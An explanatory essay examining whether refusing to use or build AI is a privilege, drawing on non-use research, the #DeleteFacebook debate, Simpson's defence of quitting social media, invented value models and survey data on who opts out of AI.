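# Is refusing AI a privilege? The objection that refusal abandons people who could benefit

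## What refusal means in computing, and three objections to it

In the study of computing, refusal is a deliberate decision, for stated reasons, not to use, build, fund or permit a technology. People have refused smartphones, social media, automated hiring and, recently, generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text and images on request. Defenders of refusal argue that some technologies do more harm than good, and that nobody has a duty to adopt or build something just because it is possible. Critics object that refusing is easy for people with other options, that it deprives people without them, and that it leaves the work to less careful builders. The strength of these objections depends on who refuses and who has to live with the decision.

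"Refusal" is also a technical term for a chatbot declining a user's request on safety grounds. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) distinguishes this sense from refusal as resistance to power. The dispute about privilege concerns only people's decisions.

### Refusal and non-use

Most people who do not use a given technology have not refused it. The term "non-use" covers every case, whether people lack money, a connection or interest, or have chosen to refuse. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people deal with computers, long paid little attention to the difference between non-use and refusal because they tended to see anyone without the product as a future user. Satchell and Dourish objected to this view in *Beyond The User* (2009) and listed six ways of not using a technology.

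Lagging adoption, the most familiar category, covers people who have not got round to using a technology. Active resistance is a deliberate effort to keep a technology out of one's life, for reasons such as privacy, health or politics. Disenchantment is grudging or partial use by people who miss how things were. Disenfranchisement covers people excluded by poverty, disability, location or poor infrastructure. In displacement, someone else operates the technology on a person's behalf, as when the only villager with a telephone relays messages for the rest. Disinterest is a lack of interest in the technology.

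Of the six forms, only active resistance is plainly refusal, though disenchantment can turn into it. Resistance need not be political either. Satchell and Dourish describe four people who agreed to blog about giving up smoking. None of them managed to quit, and their blogging dwindled; one asked why anyone would want to share that with the world. That was a reasoned decision, even if nobody would call it a protest. Satchell and Dourish offered the list as provisional and drew their illustrations from studies with other purposes, so it doesn't show how common each form is.

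*Why study technology non-use?* (2015), by Baumer, Ames and colleagues, introduced a special issue of the journal First Monday. It added that some people want to stop using a technology and do not manage it, so use can be involuntary too. It also takes up the scholar Sally Wyatt's terms "excluded" and "expelled" for people who would use a technology if they could. Whether people use a technology is therefore poor evidence of their attitude to it. In a study by Neha Kumar in the same issue, men in rural India described the women around them as incapable of using phones and incurious about them, but the women did use phones and kept fairly quiet about it. Nobody can tell whether low adoption in a poor community reflects refusal or deprivation without asking the people concerned.

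The same caution applies to builders. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, use "non-development" for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. They examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and found ethical concerns behind 81 of them, as one would expect from a database that collects harms. Their survey of practitioners produced 17 cases, of which 12 were projects that organisations had dropped and 5 were projects that respondents thought should have been dropped. Ethical concerns figured in only 3 of the 17, compared with technical trouble during development in 14 and shortage of resources in 9. The sample is tiny and came from open calls through professional networks, but it is enough to show that we can't assume anyone objected to a system because it wasn't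 built.

When a system is taken down after public criticism, the stated reason may be something else. Stanford's language model Alpaca drew complaints about misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it as a reason for taking it down.

### How the idea reached designers

Studies of non-users left open what designers should do when people do not want a product. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman argued that designers should sometimes not build it, an obvious answer that their field had rarely put in writing. (Baumer also led the First Monday essay.) They proposed three questions to ask during a project.

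One question to ask before building a technology is whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work equally well. An example is a proposal to map the warm and cool spots of a private garden with temperature sensors to decide where to plant tomatoes. Gardeners have managed this for centuries, the sensors will break and need disposal, and a neighbour probably knows the answer.

A technology might cause more trouble than the situation it addresses. For example, another research team designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, but churchgoers hesitated because they thought using a computer during the service might disturb the stillness they came for.

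A technology may solve a version of the problem that a computer can handle instead of the actual problem. For example, a carbon calculator can compare the emissions of two cars, but it doesn't address the disposal of hybrid batteries and does little to make the user consider buying a bicycle.

None of this was a general argument against technology. Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves, and one of their closing recommendations is titled "Don't Stop Building".

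A year later, Pierce's *Undesigning Technology* (2012) considered removing technology as well as not building it. Pierce uses "undesign" to mean the intentional negation of technology, which comes in degrees. Inhibition discourages a particular use, as a speed bump discourages fast driving. Displacement moves a technology out of its usual place, such as a television out of the living room. Erasure eliminates an existing technology, and foreclosure stops one that has not yet fully emerged. Pierce also asked, mainly as a provocation, whether declining to design mobile phones might itself count as a designer's action.

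### Who can refuse

Refusal is open to people in very different positions:

- A user. Several blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) chose not to use AI in their search because they preferred that employers not use it to screen them.
- A worker. The writing teachers who appear in XULA's *Conversation 122*, a podcast episode, argue for a principled refusal of generative AI in their discipline, on grounds that include labour and environmental cost. Some of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) went further and took their art off searchable platforms.
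- A designer. Pierce gives the example of a café without Wi-Fi or power sockets, where the designer wants customers to talk to one another.
- An institution. HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm, in a case that Chappidi and Singh took from the incident database.
- A government. Under the European Union's AI Act, lawmakers prohibited the systems whose risk they judged unacceptable.

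The job seekers and the teachers have little power over the systems they object to. Zong and Matias base their framework in *Data Refusal From Below* on people in this position. A legislature is at the other extreme, with a great deal of power over such systems.

### Whom a refusal binds

Self-binding refusal limits only the person or group that refuses, as when a job seeker writes a cover letter without AI. Other-binding refusal also removes the option for others, through a ban, a withdrawn product or a halt to development. A ban, for example, removes it for everyone under the law, including people who wanted the system.

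Pierce's scheme allows for both, since a customer might choose a phone contract without video, while foreclosure leaves nobody a choice. The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson, in *The Ethics of Quitting Social Media*, draws a similar line between ordinary users and "Power Players" such as executives and lawmakers. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, show what the difference means for the people affected. A boycott, however large, is a collection of voluntary decisions. When a company or a state cuts off access by mandate, it creates involuntary non-users, who are excluded even if the official who signs the order regards it as refusal.

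Refusals differ in how tightly they bind other people. A customer who wants Wi-Fi can walk to another café, but a school district is harder to leave. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal as protecting "a place and a people" from a technology by blocking its entry, where one can reasonably expect more harm than good. Refusal in this sense binds others by definition, since a superintendent who blocks a technology decides for pupils and teachers alike. Shah and colleagues add that they do not mean a universal "no", and they also count smaller acts, such as a teacher sidestepping an order to use a product.

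Refusals that bind other people also tend to be less final than they sound. Chappidi and Singh found that Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, and that Malta stopped a video surveillance programme but appointed a new board for it years later.

Self-binding refusal, which leaves other people's options alone, is not always enough, because some technologies cannot be declined by one person at a time. People who are subject to a system without being its customers can refuse it effectively only in a way that binds somebody else. Satchell and Dourish report on city residents who opposed the introduction of public digital screens and who, ideally, wanted a screen to shut down as they walked past. No resident can arrange that alone. The blind job seekers are in the same position. They can do without AI in their own applications, but they can opt out of an employer's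 screening software only by giving up on the job.

### Three objections

The privilege objection is that people with money, secure work and other ways of getting things done lose little by giving up a widely used technology, while people without them lose a great deal. A refuser who ignores this and assumes anyone could abstain mistakes an advantage for a virtue, and that kind of refusal is wrong. *Why it's not so easy to #QuitFacebook*, by someone who left the site in 2013, lists people such a refuser forgets: those whose only community of support is on Facebook, disabled people who cannot leave the house for long periods, and small businesses that find their customers there.

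This objection applies mainly to comfortable people who refuse AI for themselves, and it is strongest when they urge others to do the same. It fits poorly when the person refusing has few advantages. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* contrasts sighted applicants, who keep full access to application systems when they decline AI tools, with blind applicants, who may be rejecting tools that never fully worked for them. Refusal is clearly not easy for these blind applicants, though it is hard to distinguish from exclusion.

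The access objection hardly depends on the refuser's own circumstances. Some people get real help from a tool and have no good alternative to it. A refusal that takes the tool away, or prevents its existence, leaves them worse off, so it wrongs them unless it prevents something worse. The objection applies to other-binding refusal, such as a ban, a withdrawn product or a school district's "no", which may deprive other people of a tool in a way that closing one's own account does not. The definition in Shah and colleagues is already consistent with this principle, since it permits refusal only where the expected harm exceeds the good. The remaining dispute is over the estimate of harm and good, and who makes it.

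The ceding objection is that if careful developers refuse to build a technology, less careful ones will build it anyway and make it less safe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues this way about itself. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports that the company believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it, and that safety-focused developers should therefore stay among the leading developers. Anthropic makes money from building AI, which is a reason to examine its premises closely, though not a reason to think them false.

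The argument applies to a builder whose refusal leaves its competitors free to continue. It doesn't apply to a refusal that binds every builder, because nobody is left to take over, but it applies to some extent if a ban covers only some countries. It mostly doesn't apply to people who simply choose not to use AI.

Critics of refusal often argue both that it denies people access and that it cedes the field to rivals, but these objections conflict. When a careful company declines to build something, few people lose access if rivals supply it, and the company has ceded nothing if they don't. To make both objections at once, a critic has to claim that the rivals' version comes late, is worse, or neglects the people who needed it. That may well be true in a given case, but the critic needs separate evidence for it.

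### Why not building frontier AI binds others

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Refusing to use such a model binds only the person who refuses, as with any other product. Refusing to build one also affects everyone who would have used it, because almost nobody outside a few developers can build a substitute. One organisation in the survey by Chappidi and Singh tried to develop its own large language model to compete with industry. It lacked the computing power and data, found that buying was easier, and gave up at the evaluation stage.

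How much those people lose depends on how many developers refuse. If one company abstains while its rivals continue, users lose only that company's models, and the ceding objection is the relevant one. The access objection would apply in full if all the leading developers halted, because that would remove the option for everybody, including people in countries with no part in the decision. Since the models are general-purpose, such a halt would also remove the harmless and helpful uses along with the dangerous ones.

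However, developers who build AI also decide for other people, just as those who refuse to build it do. Anthropic itself says AI may be "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history", and a danger on that scale would also affect people who never open a chatbot. Like the residents with the public screen, they would be unable to opt out individually.

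## The argument that abstaining is a privilege

People raised the privilege objection against quitting Facebook years before they raised it against refusing AI, and Simpson's philosophical reply is also about social media. How much of that reply applies to AI depends on whether AI tools are useful for the same reasons as social networks.

### How staying off Facebook came to look elitist

The media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer, in *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption* (2012), studied people who deliberately stayed off Facebook. She interviewed 20 of them and analysed about 100 web and print publications from 2006 to early 2012. Some objected to the company's privacy policies or politics, but she was interested in how other people saw their refusal, which was mostly unfavourably. Many refusers treated their absence as a sign of good taste, so onlookers saw snobbery when they might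 have seen a criticism worth acting on. One interviewee, Bruce, and his male relatives associated staying off the site with masculine independence and seriousness, according to Scientific American's *On "Media Refusal and Conspicuous Non-Consumption"*. Portwood-Stacer concluded that refusal is a "limited tactic" against a media platform.

In a passage that HuffPost (2013) quoted, Portwood-Stacer wrote that publicly choosing to abstain "implies a certain level of cultural and economic capital". In *How We Talk About Media Refusal, Part 3*, she took the reasoning from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that people choose by taste only once their material needs are secure. A starving person, for example, does not turn down one food because she prefers another. Media use also meets practical needs, such as keeping in touch with relatives and business contacts, so rejecting a platform on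 principle is easier for someone who can meet those needs in other ways.

The study is good evidence of how people talk about refusal and how others interpret what they say. It doesn't measure what people, rich or poor, lose by leaving Facebook. Someone who refuses to use Facebook may also be right about it even if they are smug.

Another scholar, Alice Marwick, had already written about what people lose by abstaining in Social Media Collective's *If you don't like it, don't use it. It's that simple. ORLY?* (2011). She lost nothing by skipping a television show she found sexist, but a person without a mobile phone is at a serious disadvantage, which is why an American programme supplies phones to people on government assistance. She thought social media were as easy to give up as the show in some communities and as hard to give up as a phone in others. Readers of technology blogs could switch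 networks without much trouble, but for many teenagers Facebook was a necessity. Marwick disliked Facebook but stayed because she would otherwise have missed 75% of her friends' invitations. She was defending people who criticise a platform without leaving it, but by 2018 other writers were using the same point to attack people who left.

### The dispute over #DeleteFacebook

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had harvested data on more than 50 million Americans from Facebook without their knowledge. Tens of thousands of tweets urged people to delete their accounts. The journalist April Glaser replied in Slate that "Deleting Facebook is a privilege". She argued that leaving would be an act of self-harm for many people, and that users should demand a better Facebook instead.

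In *What #DeleteFacebook tech bros don't get* (2018), Jillian York, who worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the advice to delete Facebook came mostly from white men who offered no workable replacement. Some of them had asked her on Twitter why people couldn't use email or the telephone instead. She pointed out that people with chronic illnesses, marginalised identities or families spread across the world might be giving up a "vital safety net of support". York didn't oppose deleting Facebook, but she wanted those who called for a mass departure to help build something for people to move to.

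Steph Mitesser's *You can't just tell everyone to leave Facebook*, in The Outline, describes people who depended on the site. Jana King wished she could leave but believed she would lose her marketing company, which she ran through Facebook. Khalid Rahmaan, a comedian in Brooklyn, said he kind of hated the site but got his bookings there, and he hoped to become established enough to quit. Mitesser wrote that in South Africa, where Facebook offered free data, paying for data instead could cost a family a loaf of bread. She asked how much admiration the actor Will Ferrell deserved for leaving when he had a team to manage his career.

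Two other critics thought that leaving did damage whatever the leaver said to others. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights organisation Color of Change, compared leavers to "people opting out of bad schools" while others have to stay. The media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Vows of Digital Poverty*, called deactivation "the opposite of activism". He argued that if the people who care most about privacy and civil debate leave, the platform gets worse for everyone still on it.

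### The objection step by step

Simpson gathers these complaints into one argument before answering it. By "quitting" he means no longer posting or reacting on social media at all, so somebody who moves from Facebook to a rival network has not quit. The argument has four steps:

1. Quitting costs disadvantaged people more than it costs privileged people.
2. People with unmerited advantages sometimes ought to show that they recognise them and, where possible, compensate for them. This is the Privilege Principle.
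3. Quitting can widen the inequality, as leaving a bad school does.
4. Quitting makes it harder to reform a communication system that everybody has some responsibility to improve.

If all this is right, privileged people who simply withdraw are enjoying an unfair advantage and possibly increasing it.

Simpson accepts that some people lose more than others by going without social media. An affluent upbringing, a university education and the freedom to move all tend to give people many useful contacts, and social media partly make up for not having them. Keeping up with many people by other means also takes spare time, which privileged people have more of. This is plausible, but the evidence on who actually leaves is mixed. Baumer analysed a 2015 survey of 1,000 American households, and Lehigh University's *Study Reveals Socioeconomic Inequities in Facebook Use* reports that income had no significant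 effect on whether people deactivated their accounts. People who had looked for work in the previous four weeks were about twice as likely as others to have deactivated theirs. These figures don't show what people lost by leaving, and some may have been hiding old posts from employers, but they don't fit the view that quitting is mainly for the well-off.

Simpson illustrates the Privilege Principle with a woman who arranges to meet a disabled co-worker at a place that is hard for disabled people to reach. By luck, the co-worker ends up better off for having met there. Simpson thinks most of us would still find fault with her because she did not consider his disadvantage. The principle therefore concerns attitudes as well as results, which poses a problem for one of Simpson's own replies.

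Simpson also accepts that preaching about quitting is worse than quitting. Someone who finds it easy to leave and urges others to do the same implies that those who stay are morally weak, when leaving is harder for them. This is most of Mitesser and Glaser's complaint, and Simpson doesn't try to rebut it. He denies only that quitting is itself an abuse of privilege.

### Safer cars

Simpson first replies that acting in one's own interest can improve things for people who aren't yet able to do the same. Well-off drivers buy cars with the newest safety features for their own benefit, but their purchases enlarge the market and help make safer cars cheaper. Nobody accuses them of abandoning the drivers of old cars. He expects people who leave social media to encourage alternatives in the same way.

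The comparison with buying a safer car fits some people who leave social media better than others. Someone who buys a safer car still buys a car, and the money helps the manufacturer develop the next one, whereas a quitter in Simpson's strict sense has left social media altogether. Someone who moves to Mastodon, a decentralised network that York considered promising but flawed, is much closer to the car buyer but isn't a quitter by Simpson's definition. Quitters might create demand for other ways of organising parties and keeping up with friends, but Simpson's examples of this are hypothetical.

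The reply also fits poorly with the Privilege Principle. Simpson grants that most people quit for their own benefit, to protect their privacy, time or happiness. If their quitting helps others, it does so by accident, just as the meeting place happened to suit the disabled co-worker. He can appeal to the word "sometimes" in the principle, since nobody has to think about inequality every time they buy a car. But good side effects show only that the quitter isn't doing harm. To meet the principle fully, she would also have to notice who cannot follow her and do something to help them, perhaps just by continuing to invite people who are only on Facebook.

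### Weakening the convention

Simpson's stronger reply concerns conventions, by which he means patterns of behaviour that people follow mainly because others do. People who leave Facebook miss parties because hosts assume everyone will see an invitation posted there. If far fewer people used it, hosts would advertise in other ways and non-users would miss less. Each person who leaves therefore slightly weakens the pressure on everyone else to stay. He adds that conventions can be surprisingly fragile, and that a few conspicuous dissenters can sometimes end one.

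Recent evidence supports his view that many users are trapped. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment with American college students, many of whom used platforms they wished did not exist. Their behavior is much easier to explain if they were there because everyone else was than if they valued the platforms for themselves.

An invented example shows how the reply works and where it fails. Suppose a tool's value to a user is s + n × f, where s is the stand-alone value she gets regardless of how many others use it, n is the network value she would get if everyone else used it, and f is the share of others who do.

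For a social network, let s = 1 and n = 9. The network is worth 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 to a user when 90% of other people use it, and 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 when 30% do. A user gives up much less by leaving in the second case.

Suppose an AI tool that describes images to a blind user has a standalone value of s = 8 and a network value of n = 1, perhaps from tips that users share. When the share of people using the tool, f, falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its value to her drops only from 8.9 to 8.3. Even if large numbers of sighted people abstain, she would still give up almost as much by joining them.

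The social network case is less favorable to Simpson than it first looks, because users came to lose less by leaving only as the network became less useful to the people still on it. Whether those people benefit depends on where the others went. Suppose that each contact who leaves can be reached some other way, so that the alternatives are worth 1 + 9 × (1 − f). At f = 0.9 they are worth only 1.9, and the user loses 7.2 by leaving. At f = 0.3 they are worth 7.3, and she gains by leaving. In between, at f = 0.5, the network and the alternatives are both worth 5.5, so she is worse off than when everyone was in one place. If the people who leave don't regroup, the alternatives stay at 1.9. At f = 0.3 she is then still better off on the network, even though it has lost more than half its value to her.

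York's demand for replacements is therefore central to the dispute. Simpson's defence is strong if quitters move their conversations somewhere others can join, but weak if they just go quiet. Those who depended on the network most are likely to be hit worst during the change. They may eventually be better off if the platform is as harmful as both sides believe, but that gain has to be weighed against what they lose in the meantime.

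One person quitting barely changes the share of people worldwide who use Facebook (f). The journalist Josie Cox, whom Simpson quotes, argued that new subscribers in Asia and Africa would outnumber any Westerners who left. This does less damage to the case for quitting than it seems to, because the share that matters to most users is the share of their own contacts. If five people in a group of twelve friends leave, the group may make its plans elsewhere, even if Facebook's total number of users keeps rising.

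Simpson complains more broadly that critics assume social media are here to stay, and that this belief discourages people from leaving, even though their leaving might prove it wrong. He is right that the privilege objection is much weaker if the convention can be broken. But the assumption doesn't matter in the case of the image describer, because its value to a blind user hardly depends on convention.

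### Why a platform is unlike a school

Robinson's comparison with bad schools is the most serious charge because, if it holds, leaving makes the unfairness worse. Simpson answers by asking, as Immanuel Kant did, whether everyone could act on the same principle. Parents who move to a richer district want a better-than-average education for their child. Not everyone can have that, and any advantage one child gains disadvantages another. A quitter, by contrast, wants to be free of a harmful system, and would be freer of it if everyone else left too.

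This difference defeats the claim that quitters gain at other people's expense in the way that parents do, but it does not show that universal quitting would be good for everyone. The South African family in Mitesser's article would still have to pay for data even if the whole world left Facebook, because free data is a stand-alone benefit. The test establishes that everyone *could* quit consistently, but some people might still lose a lot if everyone did.

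The school comparison also has a second part, which the Kantian test doesn't address. When confident, well-connected parents leave a school, it loses the people best placed to complain. Vaidhyanathan made the same point about Facebook. Simpson answers that people can act individually and collectively at the same time. Households that install solar panels don't undermine renewable energy laws, and a person who has closed her account can still lobby for privacy laws. That seems right about legislation, but it is less convincing about pressure from inside, because someone who has quit can no longer do things like challenge a false post in a neighbourhood group.

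Gina Helfrich, quoted in Longreads, had deleted her account but acknowledged that doing so would not help pass a law protecting people's data. In *Facebook refusal*, Bowe (2013) reports a similar view from Portwood-Stacer, who called quitting an individual strategy that need not change the structure of the media. Neither remark counts against quitting, but someone who thinks she has met her responsibility for reform by quitting is open to Robinson's charge.

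### Lanier's duty to quit

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of social media, said in a 2018 interview that people privileged enough to be able to leave the platforms have "even more of a responsibility" to do so than people who depend on them. AlterNet's *Jaron Lanier* (2022) explains his reasoning that affluent users are "the one that the whole system is being funded by", because advertisers pay to reach them. By staying, he argues, they help fund a system that traps others.

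Lanier uses the Privilege Principle against the critics who rely on it. If advantages bring a duty to compensate, and privileged people can weaken the trap without losing much themselves, then leaving looks like one way to fulfill that duty. Lanier's argument also partly rebuts Robinson's charge. When affluent families leave a school district, the remaining children may lose funding they need, whereas the money Facebook loses was mostly paying for the system Lanier objects to.

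But a duty to quit needs more support than a permission to quit. Simpson himself says that we have no such duty. Earlier in the same chapter, he considers whether users are complicit in the harm that social media do, and concludes that one person's effect is too small and uncertain to create a binding obligation. This is consistent with his defence of quitters, which only has to show that they do nothing wrong, but it leaves little support for Lanier's stronger claim, except when the person has unusual influence over others, as a celebrity or a frequent party host might. A privileged user might also do more good by staying and organising other users, or by giving money to people building an alternative.

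*Vows of Digital Poverty* makes the milder suggestion that quitting might be a vocation like a monk's. Medieval society did not expect everyone to take vows, but it benefited from those who did. Similarly, quitters would keep other ways of living in view without blaming people who can't join them. The essay adds that humility will be the chief mark of sincere quitters, which would at least deal with the problem Portwood-Stacer found.

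### The charge against people who refuse AI

The same accusation now appears in arguments about AI. Codified AI's *The Privilege of Refusing AI* is a typical example. Its author, a business owner who grew up in Venezuela and learned English as an adult, writes that colleagues have corrected her English in meetings and that managers marked her down for it in performance reviews. She argues that executives who warn against AI have always had editors, assistants and ghostwriters, and that nobody told them this help was rotting their brains. *Dream machine* (2026) makes a related claim about the creative industries, where it describes opposition to AI as, in significant measure, the "defensive response of an entrenched class", though it also says that the unions and most of the other opponents it discusses are not mainly defending privilege.

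The Codified AI post combines two kinds of benefit. One is help with English, which would be very valuable even if nobody else used AI. Her managers held her mistakes against her for most of her career, long before chatbots, and would presumably continue to if every native speaker gave up AI. Widespread use may make things worse by raising the standard of polish that readers expect, but if others abstained, that could undo only this added disadvantage.

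The other benefit is a competitive advantage. The post describes a hypothetical single mother in São Paulo competing with companies that have ten times her resources, and says that a rival down the street who uses AI will replace readers who don't. If that is how AI helps her, she gains when her richer competitors refuse it. Their refusal hurts her only if their warnings discourage her from using AI, or if they persuade a government to take it away. The post claims that every article about AI's dangers makes women like her more likely to give up on it. The statistics it cites show that women and people in poorer countries use AI less, but not that warnings are the reason.

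### AI used to keep up with rivals

Much AI use at school and work is a response to what others are doing. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) measured what parents of teenagers would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. The study included more than 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers using AI, they report in the journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*.

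This finding matters because competition could work differently. If AI gives a student an edge, she might want it most when nobody else has it. Her classmates' refusal would then make it no easier for her to refuse, and Simpson's defence would fail. The parents seem to have worried more about their children falling behind than about getting them ahead, as his argument requires. Learning that many teenagers used AI also had little effect on parents' opinion of its quality, so they were apparently reacting to pressure and not simply taking its popularity as a sign that it was good.

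The same formula can describe such a student, again with invented numbers. Suppose AI saves her time worth 2, and abstaining would put her behind by up to 6, depending on how many classmates use it. By abstaining, she loses 2 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4 when 90% of them use AI and 2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8 when 30% do. This example supports Simpson better than Facebook does. Facebook's network was a real benefit that shrank as people left, but 6 × f is only the value of using AI to avoid falling behind, so she loses nothing when her classmates stop using it.

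Getting them to stop is harder. When Bursztyn and colleagues told parents about possible harms of unstructured AI use, the parents became more supportive of a ban in schools but did not become less willing to pay for AI themselves. In other words, they wanted everybody to stop together. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that, of the parents who backed a ban and still let their children use AI, a fifth feared that their children would fall behind. More than 70% of them said AI would help in the short run even though it might do long-term damage. Some of that short-run help is presumably stand-alone value, which would not shrink if other families abstained.

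Employers add another kind of pressure. The artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) tried to abstain from generative AI as a form of resistance, but felt growing pressure to use it from employers and from the companies that make their software. One illustrator's refusal won't stop a manager from wanting faster work. But if most illustrators refuse, the manager has fewer people to replace them with, so their refusals support one another as they would in a strike, more than by making AI less fashionable.

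Simpson's defence therefore covers AI uses whose value comes largely from other people's use, such as polishing job applications because rival applicants do, producing marketing copy as fast as a competitor, or using a chatbot for homework to keep up with classmates. In these cases, someone who can safely refuse makes refusal a little easier for people who can't, and Lanier's argument gives her another reason to refuse. The defence does little for tools with high stand-alone value, such as image description for blind people or translation for people without an interpreter. A sighted person who avoids AI barely helps or harms blind users, so the privilege objection has little force against her unless she tells them to abstain as well.

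### Why the defence does not extend to bans

The situation is different when a refusal binds other people. The table uses the same invented figures to compare a user's loss when others choose to abstain with her loss when a ban removes the tool for everyone. It leaves out any substitutes for the tool.

| Tool | Value at f = 0.9 | Loss to a continuing user when f falls to 0.3 | Loss under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
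| Social network | 9.1 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Image describer for a blind user | 8.9 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| AI for competitive schoolwork | 7.4 | 0 | 2 |

Under a ban on AI for competitive schoolwork, a student loses only the time AI saved her, because her competitors can't use it either. If parents and pupils want such a ban, as many did in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, it gives them what they could not get by abstaining individually. A ban harms the blind user about fifteen times as much as most other people's voluntary abstention does. A general-purpose model may serve as all of these tools, so a single decision about it imposes losses of very different sizes.

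Simpson's defense of quitters also depends on the fact that they bind only themselves. He describes them as accepting short-term losses to upset a harmful convention, whereas a ban imposes losses on other people too. He adds that one person's quitting has a tiny impact, and is therefore in keeping with that person's "rightful share of control over our shared conditions". The heads of a few AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, would exercise far more than an individual's share of control if they halted frontier AI.

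Such a halt could still be right. Simpson expects lawmakers and executives to deal with the main harms of social media, and he would hardly object to regulation in principle. But a halt needs a different justification. It would have to prevent harm serious enough to outweigh the stand-alone benefits it withholds, and the people ordering it would need the authority to decide for everyone else. The Privilege Principle also applies more strongly to these people than to somebody closing a Facebook account, since most of them could pay for a doctor, a tutor or an assistant if the AI version never arrived.

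## Who refuses AI, and what it costs them

The privilege objection depends partly on the factual claim that people who refuse a technology are mostly those who can easily do without it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 can test this for AI only if they distinguish people who decided against using it from people who never got round to it, and most don't.

### Income predicts use but not refusal

The best data come from the US Census Bureau, which recently added questions about AI to its online Household Pulse Survey. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed the answers of 7,209 adults. AI use rose with income, from 39% in households earning less than $25,000 a year to 76% in those earning $150,000 or more. The gap by education was about as large, with 42% of people who had not been to college using AI, compared with 80% of people with a graduate degree.

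The Census Bureau also asked whether people had actively opted out of AI. Among the 2,062 non-users who answered yes or no, 32.4% had. Ford and Ford estimated how each characteristic was related to opting out, holding the others equal. They found no consistent relationship with income and none with education. Women who didn't use AI were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out. Compared with white non-users, Asian non-users were 35 points less likely to have opted out, and Black and Hispanic non-users were each about 10 points less likely, though the result for Black non-users is statistically weaker.

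Rich and poor non-users are therefore about equally likely to be refusers. But non-users are far more common among the poor, so refusers probably are too. If 32.4% of non-users opt out deliberately at every income level, refusers make up about 20% of adults in the lowest income group and 8% in the highest.

That estimate is rough and may exaggerate the difference. The survey counts people as users if anybody in their household has used AI, so it misses refusers who live with a user, and well-off households are more likely to include a user. The estimate also leaves out the 583 non-users who weren't sure or gave no answer. Ford and Ford looked only at non-users, so somebody who uses AI to look things up but refuses to write with it doesn't count as a refuser. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal is mainly a habit of the rich. The figures on race fit the idea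 of refusal as a privilege better, since white non-users were the most likely to say they had opted out.

### Reasons for not using AI

Price seems to keep few Americans from using AI. Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* reports a survey of 517 non-users in summer 2025. Fewer than 5% said AI was too expensive, while 38% didn't trust it, 27% were concerned about its impact on society and 12% about the environment. Poverty may still matter less directly, for example if someone has no use for a chatbot in their job.

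*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey of 5,119 US adults that February, in which 51% said they never used chatbots. Of these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers and 29% not knowing how to use them. Only 5% thought they were very or extremely likely to use one in the next year. The survey offered five possible reasons, but not cost or moral objections, so it can't show how many people refuse on principle.

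The reasons people give for not using AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 64% of non-users in the European Union said their main reason was that they felt no need for generative AI, and only 7% named privacy or security. INE, Spain's statistics office, let people give several reasons, and 44% of Spanish non-users included privacy or security. The format probably explains much of that gap, because many people both object to AI and have no use for it, but can name only one of these as their main reason. It is debatable whether these people have refused AI, since they might start using it if it became useful to them.

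Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Eurostat found that 48% of people in Denmark but only 18% in Romania had used generative AI in the previous three months. These figures don't show whether Romanians who hadn't used it object to it, can't use it or haven't heard of it. In the poorest countries, lack of access is a much more likely explanation for low use than refusal. Low-income countries account for less than 1% of global ChatGPT traffic, according to research that Ford and Ford cite.

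### Refusers with little power

Interviews show better than surveys what refusal is like for people with few advantages. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* reports interviews with 17 people, 10 of them unemployed, between June and September 2024. One participant had applied for more than 20 jobs in the past year without using AI, and hoped to "help set the standard" for hiring without it. They feared that software would reject anyone who ticked a box saying they didn't drive, whereas a human recruiter might call the applicant anyway.

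Two others who avoided AI had less political reasons. One had not found it helpful, and the other got a job through an informational interview, with a résumé that a relative had helped to write. The study concludes that people who avoided AI tools "succeeded" with traditional methods, but its list of participants shows that two of these three were unemployed. This doesn't mean refusal kept them out of work, since some participants who used AI to get past employers' filters, for instance by asking ChatGPT which keywords a screening system would look for, were unemployed too.

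The 15 American artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, who all identified as queer, were more openly political. In interviews between March and May 2024, eight said they never used generative AI and six said they rarely did. They objected to companies training models on artists' work without consent, and several abstained in solidarity with artists whose jobs were at risk. One felt she had betrayed her values by asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept. Another now shows art only in person, which keeps it away from AI companies but also from most of its potential audience.

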